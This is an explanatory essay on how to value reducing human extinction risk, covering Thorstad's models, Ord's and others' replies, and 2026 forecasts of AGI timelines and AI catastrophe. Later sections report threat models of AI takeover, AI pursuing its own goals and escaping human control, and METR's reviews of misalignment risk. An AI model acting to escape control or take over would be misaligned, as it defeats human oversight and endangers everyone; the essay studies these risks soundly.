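Nobody knows the true hazard, and this uncertainty changes the calculation. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% a year, and stays constant over time. Humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37% if the hazard is low and almost zero if it is high, so the overall chance is about 18%. Using the average hazard of 0.55% instead gives a 0.4% chance, which is too low by a factor of about 45.

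| Years ahead | Survival at 0.1% | Survival at 1% | Average survival | Constant hazard that gives the same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 95% | 0.54% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.45% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | 18% | 0.17% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | almost zero | 0.3% | 0.11% |

The rate in the last column falls even though neither possible hazard changes. If the hazard is 1%, humanity will almost certainly be extinct within 1,000 years, so nearly all of its chance of surviving that long comes from the possibility that the hazard is 0.1%. Survival is also evidence for the lower hazard. If humanity survives a century and learns nothing else new, it should raise the probability of the lower hazard from 50% to about 71%.

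The general argument comes from Weitzman's *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), which is about uncertain interest rates, not extinction. Weitzman argued that analysts should average the discount factors from each possible future instead of averaging the rates. Futures with high rates soon add almost nothing to that average, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible one. Economists later disputed this result, because averaging an investment's future value instead of its present value seems to make the rate rise. That puzzle doesn't affect extinction hazards, because the overall chance of survival is the weighted average of the chances under each possible hazard rate.

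*Extinction risk and longtermism* uses the same reasoning to choose between Stern's annual extinction risk of 0.1% and Ng's of 0.01%. The first implies an expected future of 1,000 years and the second 10,000, so someone who finds them equally credible should expect 5,500 years. A constant annual risk of about 0.018% would give the same result, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. Over the next century, however, the effective annual rate is about 0.054%, roughly the simple average of the two.

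The hazard itself may also fall. The essay uses researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt's distinction between continuing risks and transition risks. Asteroids and nuclear weapons are continuing risks because the total danger grows for as long as we are exposed to them. The arrival of AI far more capable than humans may be a transition risk, which could kill everyone at the start but leave little danger if humanity gets through it. According to the essay, some risk might remain unless a benign AI gained a permanent advantage over its rivals, and such capable AI may also turn out to be impossible, in which case that danger never existed.

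Whether extinction risk is constant or concentrated in this century makes little difference over the next hundred years but a great deal over longer periods. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives about a 90% chance of surviving the next hundred years. So does a one-off 10% risk this century combined with a continuing risk of 0.01% a year. Over 10,000 years, the chance of survival is less than 1 in 22,000 in the first case and about 1 in 3 in the second.

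### Does humanity have only 8,200 years left?

A pessimist about the long run might accept that the present is unusually dangerous but deny that the risk of extinction will ever disappear. Old threats such as nuclear weapons may persist, new technologies may create more, and dangerous tools may become cheaper and easier to use. If the risk is highest this century, falls over the next, and then stays at 1 in 10,000 a year for ever, one estimate is that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years. That would mean about a trillion more people, far fewer than longtermists often expect. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would give 10,000 years, and the higher risk over the next two centuries accounts for the difference.

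The estimate of around 8,200 years rises sharply if humanity has even a small chance of becoming permanently safe. If the risk of extinction fell to one in a million per century and stayed there, humanity could expect to last 100 million years. A 50% chance of reaching that state would add 50 million years to our expected future, a 1% chance would add a million, and a one in 10,000 chance would add 10,000, more than doubling the original estimate. Anyone who defends that estimate must therefore be almost certain that humanity will never reach such a state.

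That degree of certainty is hard to justify. Better detection and sterilisation might stop epidemics early, and settlements in space might put some people beyond the reach of any one disaster. Well-behaved AI systems might heavily outnumber dangerous ones and enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction. All of this is speculative, and it seems optimistic to assume better than even odds of success. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests, as a subjective judgement, a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Those odds would be more than enough to overturn the estimate.

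A stronger defence of the pessimistic view is that the safe state might not be safe enough. If AI still carried a 1% chance of causing extinction each century, humanity could expect to last only about 10,000 years after reaching it. The hopeful view therefore needs an extreme version of the time-of-perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. In the extreme version, the risk becomes tiny and stays that way for millions of years. In Thorstad's models, the value of reducing extinction risk depends heavily on the same assumption.

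The 8,200-year estimate could also raise the value of saving lives today if the population never made up for a death. If each person who survives has just enough descendants to replace them, and people live for about 88 years, saving one child from malaria would add about 93 later lives, and bednets would deserve credit for those lives too. If families instead tend to grow until the population reaches what its resources can support, the loss of one child reduces the number of people for only a few generations, whereas extinction would leave nobody to make up the loss.

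## If future lives count fully, how much is a cut in extinction risk worth?

If future welfare counts in full, the value of reducing extinction risk depends on how much welfare would follow, and longtermists expect a great deal. Their critic David Thorstad also counts future lives in full, but he thinks longtermists have overestimated how much future there is to save.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began by estimating how many possible lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly ten trillion stars, and he supposed that each could support ten billion people. If humanity will eventually settle all of it, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives. If the stars instead powered computers running simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

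Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should accept a very long delay in developing technology in exchange for a little more safety, even though this argument seems to favor developing it as fast as possible. A delay loses a small part of a future that might last for billions of years, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, raising the probability of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of that, or ten million years.

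In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) recounts a more modest version that Bostrom published in 2013, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds. If one billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

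### What would $10 million buy?

Greaves and MacAskill apply the same reasoning to particular projects, using three estimates of the number of future lives. The most cautious is 10¹⁴, which assumes ten billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, which is about how long a typical mammal species lasts. The middle estimate is 10¹⁸, and the main one is 10²⁴. They think any reasonable figure is at least as high as the main estimate, because even a 0.01% chance that people fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total.

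"The Case for Strong Longtermism" considers spending up to $1.2 billion to find every undetected asteroid more than ten kilometres across. The chance that one hits Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. The paper assumes that such an impact has a 1% chance of killing everyone and that advance warning would remove 5% of that risk. For pandemics, it assumes a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction this century and that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1% of that risk. For AI, it assumes at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century and that $1 billion of well-targeted work would remove 1% of that risk.

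The table converts their results into the expected number of lives saved by the $10 million budget from the opening example. The same money saves about 2,500 people if spent on bednets.

| Use of $10 million | If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 3 | 30,000 | 30 billion |
| Pandemic preparedness | 2,000 | 20 million | 20 trillion |
| AI safety and policy | 10 million | 100 billion | 10¹⁷ |

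In the first column, only AI work beats bednets, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard data exist on how much catastrophe a billion dollars of AI safety work prevents. But their guess would have to be 4,000 times too high before bednets beat AI work.

The table's columns matter more than its rows. Humanity can expect another 10,000 centuries only if the risk of extinction averages about 0.01% per century. Many of the people who worry most about extinction put this century's risk at one in six or one in five. If the risk stayed at one in five per century, humanity could expect only four more centuries, or 40 billion lives instead of 10¹⁴.

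### Thorstad's Simple Model

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what follows if extinction risk never falls. He starts with a model that Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised, as he acknowledged in an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). In the model, every century that humanity completes is worth the same amount, *v*, every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

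Humanity completes *i* centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^i, so the future is worth

V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of completing this century rises by *fr*. If humanity does complete it, the gain is this century plus the whole expected future after it, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or simply *v*/*r*. The project is therefore worth

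fr × v/r = fv

In this model, the value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk saves humanity in 2% of cases and adds an average of five centuries each time. Removing a tenth of a 1% risk saves humanity in only 0.1% of cases but adds an average of a hundred centuries each time. Both cuts are worth a tenth of a century. Even eliminating all of this century's risk would be worth just one century, so no such cut can have astronomical value in this model.

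The value is still large. At ten billion lives per century, a tenth of a century is a billion lives, and saving that many people with bednets at $4,000 each would cost $4 trillion. To match the 2,500 lives that bednets would save, the biosecurity team's $10 million would have to remove about one part in four million of this century's extinction risk. It is hard to know whether any project does this, but the standard isn't obviously out of reach. In an online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord similarly says that persistent high risk would reduce the value of prevention from overwhelming to merely large.

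### Bigger cuts and better centuries

Comparing cuts of equal percentage points weakens the pessimist's case further. A pessimist might ask for this comparison on the grounds that halving a 20% risk is harder than halving a 2% risk. But a cut of *f* points is worth *fv*/*r*, which falls as the risk *r* rises. Going from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while going from 2% to 1% is worth half a century.

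Perhaps later centuries will be better than this one, with more people or happier ones. In linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, and a cut of *f* in this century's risk is worth *fv*/*r*. In quadratic growth the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much, and the cut is worth *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*². Thorstad also considers cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in every direction at a steady speed. These are the values, in present-day centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk:

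| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is largest for people who think extinction is unlikely. Under quadratic growth, an optimist who puts the risk at 0.2% values the same proportional cut more than 10,000 times as highly as a pessimist who puts it at 20%.

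If value grows by a constant percentage per century, and that percentage exceeds the extinction risk per century by enough, the expected value summed over all future centuries is infinite. Thorstad doubts such growth could last. If income per person rose by 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, and being a million times richer does not make a person a million times better off.

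A project might also make every later century safer, for example by founding a permanent institution. Removing a fraction *f* of the risk in every century is worth *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths, from 20% to 2%, is worth 45 centuries. That is a small gain for an institution that would have to outlast every government in history.

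### What a short time of perils changes

Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best option is the time-of-perils hypothesis, the idea that the danger is temporary. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets inventing the means to destroy themselves. Some survive by learning to limit what they do, and the others perish.

Let the perilous period last *N* centuries, counting this one, with a risk of *r* in each. Afterwards the risk falls to a much lower level, *s*, and stays there. When the safe period begins, the expected future is worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*. As before, a project that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of completing the century by *fr*. Humanity must then survive the remaining *N* − 1 perilous centuries, which it does with probability (1 − *r*)^(N−1). The project's value is

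fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part comes from the perilous centuries and can never exceed *fv*, the value in the Simple Model. The second part comes from the safe period and can be much larger. Suppose the perilous period lasts two centuries with a 20% risk in each, and the project removes a tenth of this century's. The chance that the project makes the difference and humanity also survives the second century is 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, the safe future is worth 999 centuries and the project is worth about 16. If the later risk is 0.01%, the project is worth about 160. (A sentence in the penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but the draft's own formula and table give 16.)

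| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

A cut in extinction risk therefore has high value only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so surviving the weekend is worth a great deal of trouble. The other faces it for a year and has practically no chance of surviving, so might do better to enjoy the time left.

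How short the perilous period must be depends on how dangerous it is. If the risk during that period were 1% per century instead of 20%, humanity would have a good chance of surviving fifty such centuries. With a later risk of 0.01% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth about six centuries, compared with 0.1 centuries in the bottom right corner of the table.

Assuming a time of perils also restores the ordinary idea that greater dangers deserve more effort, up to a point. With two perilous centuries and a risk of 0.1% per century afterward, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth two centuries if the risk in each perilous century is 2%, and sixteen if it is 20%. The value that comes from the safe period is highest when *r*, the risk in each perilous century, is 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of perilous centuries. With two perilous centuries, prevention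 is therefore most valuable when the risk is 50%. Ng's house with two dangerous summers follows the same pattern.

The second condition is very hard to meet. A later risk of 0.1% per century is about one in 100,000 a year, a hundred times lower than the figure Stern used. Ord puts the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about 0.01% per century. Humanity would therefore have to eliminate almost all the danger it creates for itself to reach the bottom row of the table, and also protect itself from nature to go much beyond it.

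### Would the danger really end?

Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, which seems a reason to expect more danger. Someone who expects the danger to fall needs to explain what will change.

Sagan argued that humanity had grown powerful without growing wise, but might still become wise. Ord builds on this by treating humanity as a single agent, now in its adolescence, which could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks the idea lacks detail. He calculates that unity would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to a country with 5% of the world's population, because it would then have twenty times as many people to protect. India and China, which each have more than 15%, would have less than seven times as many. Voters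 may also reject any government that is much more patient than they are.

The limit of twenty is less certain than it looks, because unity could reduce risk by removing reasons for conflict as well as by widening concern. Countries in a united world would have little reason to aim nuclear weapons at each other, and a laboratory without rivals would have less reason to cut corners. But even if such changes reduced a 20% risk twentyfold, to 1%, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth at most 1.6 centuries (top row of the table).

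Ord's more specific proposal is a constitution for humanity that commits each generation to stay within its share of a finite budget of existential risk, with the shares shrinking over time. For example, if the risk were 5% in one century, 2.5% in the next, and continued to halve each century, it would add up to 10% over all time. Humanity would then have about a 90% chance of never going extinct from the risks the budget covers. No institution has ever enforced a commitment for so long, and Ord agrees that keeping the risk down would not be easy.

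The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a different explanation in 2020. In his model, some workers produce consumption goods and others produce safety. Each sector's output is its number of workers multiplied by a power of its technology, which gives C = A^α × L_c for consumption and H = B^α × L_h for safety. The hazard is proportional to C^ε/H^β, so consumption raises it and safety lowers it.

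If both exponents in the hazard are 1 and the two technologies improve equally fast, growth alone leaves the hazard unchanged. It falls only when workers move from consumption to safety, and raising the share in safety from 1% to 50% would cut it by a factor of 99. Aschenbrenner argues that a sufficiently rich society would want to make this shift, because extra consumption adds less to people's welfare as they get richer, while they have more to lose. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, and consumption isn't much better at creating risk than safety work is at reducing it, the hazard eventually falls exponentially towards zero under the best policy. It may rise for centuries first, a pattern that economists call an environmental Kuznets curve when it occurs in pollution.

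Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but has three doubts. First, most pessimists fear AI and engineered pathogens more than consumption, and these dangers grow with technology, which the model treats as an input to both sectors. Second, safety work can itself be dangerous, since a country that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. Third, the result describes the best policy, but real governments face elections every few years and would rather let others pay for global safety.

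Aschenbrenner's later version with Philip Trammell makes the hazard depend on the level of technology and still finds that, under broad conditions, the hazard rises and then falls. This answers much of the first doubt but not the third, because the fall still depends on society choosing a good policy.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, since a disaster of either kind is very unlikely to hit two planets at once. But if Ord is right that natural risk this century is about 1 in 10,000 and total risk is 1 in 6, eliminating natural risk would barely reduce the total. Thorstad suspects that an AI able to take over the Earth could also deal with a few colonists on Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, since a disaster would take years to travel between them, but we won't have them for thousands of years. If the risk is 20% per century,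 humanity will almost certainly be extinct by then.

Advanced AI could end the perilous period much sooner, for instance if a single system controlled civilisation and could prevent every other catastrophe. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but sets it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. This leaves a large gap in his argument, since many pessimists think AI is both the main danger and the most likely way to end the perilous period.

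Greaves and MacAskill say such a system could last because it could watch every part of society, copy itself indefinitely and never grow old. They present this mainly as a danger, because the system might pursue its own goals or preserve a dictator's ideology for as long as civilisation exists. In Thorstad's formula, AI could therefore make *s* tiny while also making the later centuries worth much less than *v*, or even bad. Longtermists have to estimate the chance of a future that is both safe and good. They can also help by improving the future that an AI would make permanent.

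### Are the longtermists' calculations mistaken?

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad says that well-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction confuse two kinds of risk, ignore other dangers, and assume the population will stay large. Ord replies that these are disagreements about modelling assumptions, and that Thorstad's assumptions are more misleading than the ones he criticises.

The confusion concerns Bostrom's 2013 estimate that cutting extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 100 million lives, which sounds like a large return for a small effort. Thorstad points out that the estimate holds only if the cut applies to the total risk over the next billion years. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires an average risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the pessimist's 20%. People today may be able to reduce the risk in this century and perhaps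 the next few, but they have little control over the risk a million years from now.

Ord answers that the project only has to help humanity survive until this enormous fall in risk happens for other reasons, and he thinks there is at least a small chance that the fall will happen. The nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid, belongs to a family that has survived for about 500 million years, so very low extinction rates occur in nature. Ord says Bostrom's calculation requires only a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that humanity reaches a rate like this.

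Ord is right that the project need not cause the fall in risk, but a small chance of that fall isn't enough to support Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake and a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the safe state, a reduction of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk saves about 100 lives in expectation from that possibility. To reach 100 million, longtermists need either much better odds of safety or a much larger future, such as one that includes space settlement.

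The second criticism is about background risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the extinction risk from biological threats. They used three models that differ only in how likely a biological catastrophe is. All three assume that ten billion people would live on Earth for another million years, but something other than a plague could kill humanity in that time. Thorstad recalculates their results with a total risk of 20% per century. He also counts only the benefit to this century, since he doubts that spending now would make distant centuries safer.

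| Cost per year of life saved | Millett and Snyder-Beattie | With 20% total risk | With 20% total risk and a benefit only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| Model 2 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Model 3 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100. Biosecurity costs less than this in two of the three models in the original estimates, but more in all three after both corrections. The cost depends heavily on the total risk. If that risk is 1% per century and the benefit is still limited to this century, the cost in Model 3 is $1,800 to $5,000.

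Ord thinks it is reasonable to assume humanity will last as long as a typical species, but more contentious to assume the risk will stay high. He adds that a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would alone make humanity's expected future longer than a million years. He is more interested in a problem Thorstad raises in a footnote. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the risk of catastrophe and the length of the future separately and multiply them, even though a world with more catastrophes will usually have a shorter future.

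Third, Thorstad questions the assumption that people will fill whatever space they have. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries they have fewer than two. If the world average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, according to one projection. At ten billion lives per century, that is two or three centuries of births, compared with the 10,000 centuries in Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate. A war or famine that killed many people without threatening extinction might also reduce the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would.

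Even a rapid expansion into space gives much smaller totals if settlers take time to fill each planet. Christian Tarsney compared spending $1 million on 10,000 years of healthy life now with spending it to improve humanity's chances of surviving the next thousand years. He assumed that people would later settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and found that improving survival was the better use of the money if the later extinction risk was below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad assumed instead that each colony would grow for a thousand years before anyone left for the next star, five light years away. The risk would then have to be below about 0.15% per century.

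Slower settlement is more realistic, but projecting today's birth rates over the whole future seems much less realistic. With an average of 1.66 children forever, the population would eventually die out, but over thousands of years some culture or government might well respond. Ord calls the capacity of the available space a simple, defensible proxy for the population, and prefers it to extending current trends for millions of years. He accepts that longtermists should include permanent decline among their scenarios, but says it wouldn't change the expected value much. For example, a 90% chance of 30 billion future lives and a 10% chance of 10¹⁴ still gives an expected number of about 10¹³.

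### How confident must we be that safety will come?

Both sides have mostly used one fixed forecast at a time, in steps of at least a century. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research group Rethink Priorities, extends the model so that risk and value can change every year. It also lets a project's effect last for any number of years, which he calls persistence. The report considers constant, linear, quadratic and cubic growth in value, as well as logistic growth, which takes off and then levels out.

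In one of his examples, the risk of extinction is 0.22% a year for a century, which adds up to about 20%, and 0.01% a year afterwards. He assumes that the world ends after 10,000 years in any case and that each year of survival is equally good. A law that halved the risk for five years would then be worth about 29 years of human existence, and one that halved it for fifty years would be worth about 290. A funder choosing between two policies that are equally effective at first should therefore care a lot about which one the next government is more likely to repeal.

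Funders don't know which forecast of future risk is right, and a small chance of lasting safety matters as much here as it did for the 8,200-year estimate. Suppose again that the risk is 20% in each of two perilous centuries, and that a project cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the risk then falls to one in a million per century, the project is worth about 16,000 centuries. Someone who gives that forecast only a 10% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20% forever, should value the project at about 1,600 centuries. At a 1% chance, the value is about 160 centuries. It falls below one century only if the chance is less than about 1 in 18,000.

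In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill us before we reached it. Together these reduce the value of prevention by a factor of 100, which is very small compared with estimates of 10³⁰ or more future people. Thorstad's corrections would defeat the longtermist case only if the probability of a large future fell as fast as its size increased, and Bentham's Bulldog sees no reason to be sure that it does.

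He also argues that the future could be extremely valuable even if it is short, since a civilisation with advanced technology might create vast numbers of happy digital minds before it died out. The formula supports this. If each century after the perilous period were worth a thousand times as much as this one, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth about 64 centuries like this one, even if the later risk stayed at 20%.

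In reply, one reader says that this is no longer the argument that made longtermism attractive. The original argument was that dangerous technology threatens a large future, so we should reduce the danger. The new one also assumes that some technology will eliminate nearly all other risks and that people will use it to create an enormous population. Many funders don't believe in superintelligent AI and may reasonably give these further steps a low probability. The reader also complains that hardly any calculations for actual longtermist projects include these complications.

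Even if such small chances of huge outcomes should guide spending, the multiplication can go wrong. It assumes that lasting safety is as likely when the project prevents extinction as it is in general. Suppose that lasting safety will come only if advanced AI is easy to control, and that a project prevents extinction only if AI is hard to control. The project would then save humanity only in worlds where the danger continues, and would be worth about 0.1 centuries instead of 1,600. A funder therefore needs to estimate how likely lasting safety is in the cases where the project prevents extinction.

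## How likely are a near-term AI transition and human extinction, and how good are the estimates?

Forecasts made in 2026 range from a one-in-three chance of superhuman AI within a year to a less than 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. Estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or a permanent loss of human control this century range from about one in a million to 95%. Much of this spread is because people answered different questions.

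### When might the transition come?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial AI system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

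The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

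The survey also asked how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that its impact will rank with that of agriculture or the rise of humans, above "technologies of the century" such as electricity. This outcome is the closest match to an AI transition, and its probability is well above the 20% given for AGI by 2039. Panelists may think that AI can transform society without meeting the strict standard for AGI. The gap may also exist partly because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians.

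People who work on AI risk expect a much earlier date. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045. The survey defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, including physical jobs. That definition is harder to meet in one respect, so it is unlikely to explain why the date is 17 years earlier. Selection is a better explanation, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to work on AI safety.

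Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. When the institute's panel began its spring survey, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Forecasts in an earlier tournament were also too low. According to You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent*, its superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7%, and its AI experts 24.6%, to the results that AI models achieved on four benchmarks in 2025. Misses like these are a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, though they don't prove that a forecast for 2050 is wrong.

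### How likely is it to end in disaster?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The expert panel considered this catastrophe from 19 May to 10 June 2026, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

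| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts also include disasters that fall short of extinction. One that killed 10% of people would leave more than seven billion alive, so the chance of extinction must be lower, perhaps much lower.

To get a single figure from the table, a reader needs the probability of each scenario. In the panel's 2025 survey, experts on average expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. This is a forecast of panelists' opinions, not the probability of rapid progress, because someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to disagree. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first reported the figure as a plain probability and changed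 the wording after critics objected.

The safety leaders estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. They interpreted disempowerment differently. One put extinction itself below 10%, and another would not count a future as disempowerment if AI systems ran things but human values still had a major influence.

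Some people give high estimates for extinction alone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

Older estimates are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at one in ten. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. A 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers found medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports these survey medians and uses a baseline of 1% in its own model of spending.

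### Christiano, METR and the sceptics

In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent the main method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military.

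A week later, speaking as a private citizen, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the risk near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. A constant 10% a year would give about 27% over three years, so the higher figure implies greater danger in later years, fewer precautions, or both.

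The best evidence for rapid progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

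METR also investigated whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

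METR's view of the danger from existing models is much less alarming. Anthropic had reported that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

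These findings are compatible with Christiano's warning, which concerns future models. If today's systems are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, that safety may not last when capabilities are growing this fast. But METR's reviews don't support 10% over any other figure. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control.

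Sceptics doubt that success on checkable tasks will carry over to everything else. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on such open-ended work.

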